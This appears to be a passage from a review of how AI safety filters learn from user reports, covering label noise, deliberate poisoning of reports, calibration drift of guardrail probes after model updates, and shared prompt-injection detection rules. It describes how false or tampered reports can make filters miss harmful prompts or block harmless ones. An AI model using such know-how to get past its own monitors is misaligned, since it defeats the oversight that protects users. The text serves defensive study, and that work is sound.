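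In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) simulated AI-agent filters that learn from occasional user reports and measured how much mistaken reports harmed them. One system turned reports into general rules. Its F1 score fell from 0.936 when every report was correct to 0.857 when a fifth had the wrong label, because one mistaken report could become a rule that affected many later decisions. The score of a system that stored individual cases fell less, from 0.891 to 0.863, because a wrong case affected only similar requests.

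Their own system, LiSA, also learns general rules but waits for repeated evidence before using them. It estimates each rule's accuracy cautiously, based on how many reports have supported or contradicted it. If the estimate is the value that the rule's true accuracy exceeds with 90% probability, a rule with no contradicting reports scores 0.32 after one supporting report and 0.81 after ten. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, LiSA scored 0.917 with this safeguard and 0.854 without it.

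The wrong labels in these tests were random, however, and random mistakes rarely support the same conclusion. An attacker can send false reports that agree, so repeated evidence is much stronger when it comes from independent sources. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, found that manipulated reports can make a rapid-response filter block harmless requests or miss harmful ones.

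### Checking where reports come from

Operators already get many of their reports from people they know. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for reports of serious jailbreaks, and researchers must apply to take part. OpenAI has worked with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to find weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. After each round of testing, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tested them again. An operator can question a known reporter about a doubtful finding and give less weight to reporters who have been wrong before.

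These arrangements exist mainly to find attacks. They may also help against false reports, but this has not been measured. The same is true of Sangfor's rule that staff must confirm a problem before an update begins. Ming and colleagues say this keeps the process "hard to poison", but they did not test it with manipulated reports.

Checking sources is also harder when reports come from monitoring the public or from online forums. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found that updates from outside sources improved a filter's detection, as did updates based on its own failures, so ignoring unfamiliar sources would mean losing some of that improvement. Bursztein's advice to limit each source's share of the training data is hard to follow when only one source has reported a new attack.

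### Testing an update before release

Researchers have measured the effects of updates much more thoroughly. The basic test is to run the new filter on harmless requests it has not trained on and count how many it blocks. This test, like RONI, which rejects training messages by their measured effect, can catch a harmful change even if nobody knows which report caused it. The test set needs to cover specialised subjects separately, because an average over all requests could hide a rise in blocked requests like the one Anthropic found on biology questions.

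An update that passes a test may still not be useful. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), changes to a safety classifier had to pass a check, and if none passed, a fuller retraining followed. The accepted changes improved detection of unseen harmful cases in only 44 of 79 repairs.

An operator should repeat the test even when only the main model has changed, because some filters read that model's internal activity, and a new version can shift their scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each filter of this kind to flag 1% of harmless prompts. After one model update, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

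A standard measure of how well the filter ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones hardly changed, because it doesn't depend on the threshold. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought false positives back to the target in all nine cases in the study's first phase. The operator also has to protect those stored prompts, because when the researchers tampered with 1% of them, the reset filter missed nearly all harmful prompts.

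### Reviewing shared rules

Some filters learn written rules that operators can read and share. *CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for protecting AI agents from malicious instructions in the files and web pages they read. When the system misses an attack, a language model proposes new detection rules. Each rule must match every sample of the attack and flag no more than one of five harmless samples.

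Five samples are too few to show that a rule is safe, because a rule that wrongly flagged 10% of harmless text would still pass about 92% of the time. The system therefore also removes rules that are too broad, which cut 24 candidate rules to four in the main experiment. Those four reduced the success rate of a new set of attacks from 77–80% to about 39%. In a separate test, where nine families of attack arrived one after another, the false positive rate stayed at 1.6% as the system added rules. A later update to the main experiment's rules raised the rate there from 0.4% to 2.0%, so the operator has to keep measuring it.

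If the system has no sample of the attack, a new rule has a trial period in which it only records what it would have blocked. The rule can take effect only if it makes at least one confirmed detection and no false positives. Liang and colleagues describe this safeguard but do not measure its effect separately.

Sharing rules among operators could protect many of them quickly but could also spread a bad rule, much as false verdicts spread between antivirus firms. Liang and colleagues' system turns sharing off by default and never activates another user's rule automatically. They propose that each shared rule pass automatic tests, a separate automated review and an audit by human experts before anyone adopts it. They have not tested this process against a deliberate poisoning campaign, and they acknowledge that a plausible but harmful rule might get past the experts.
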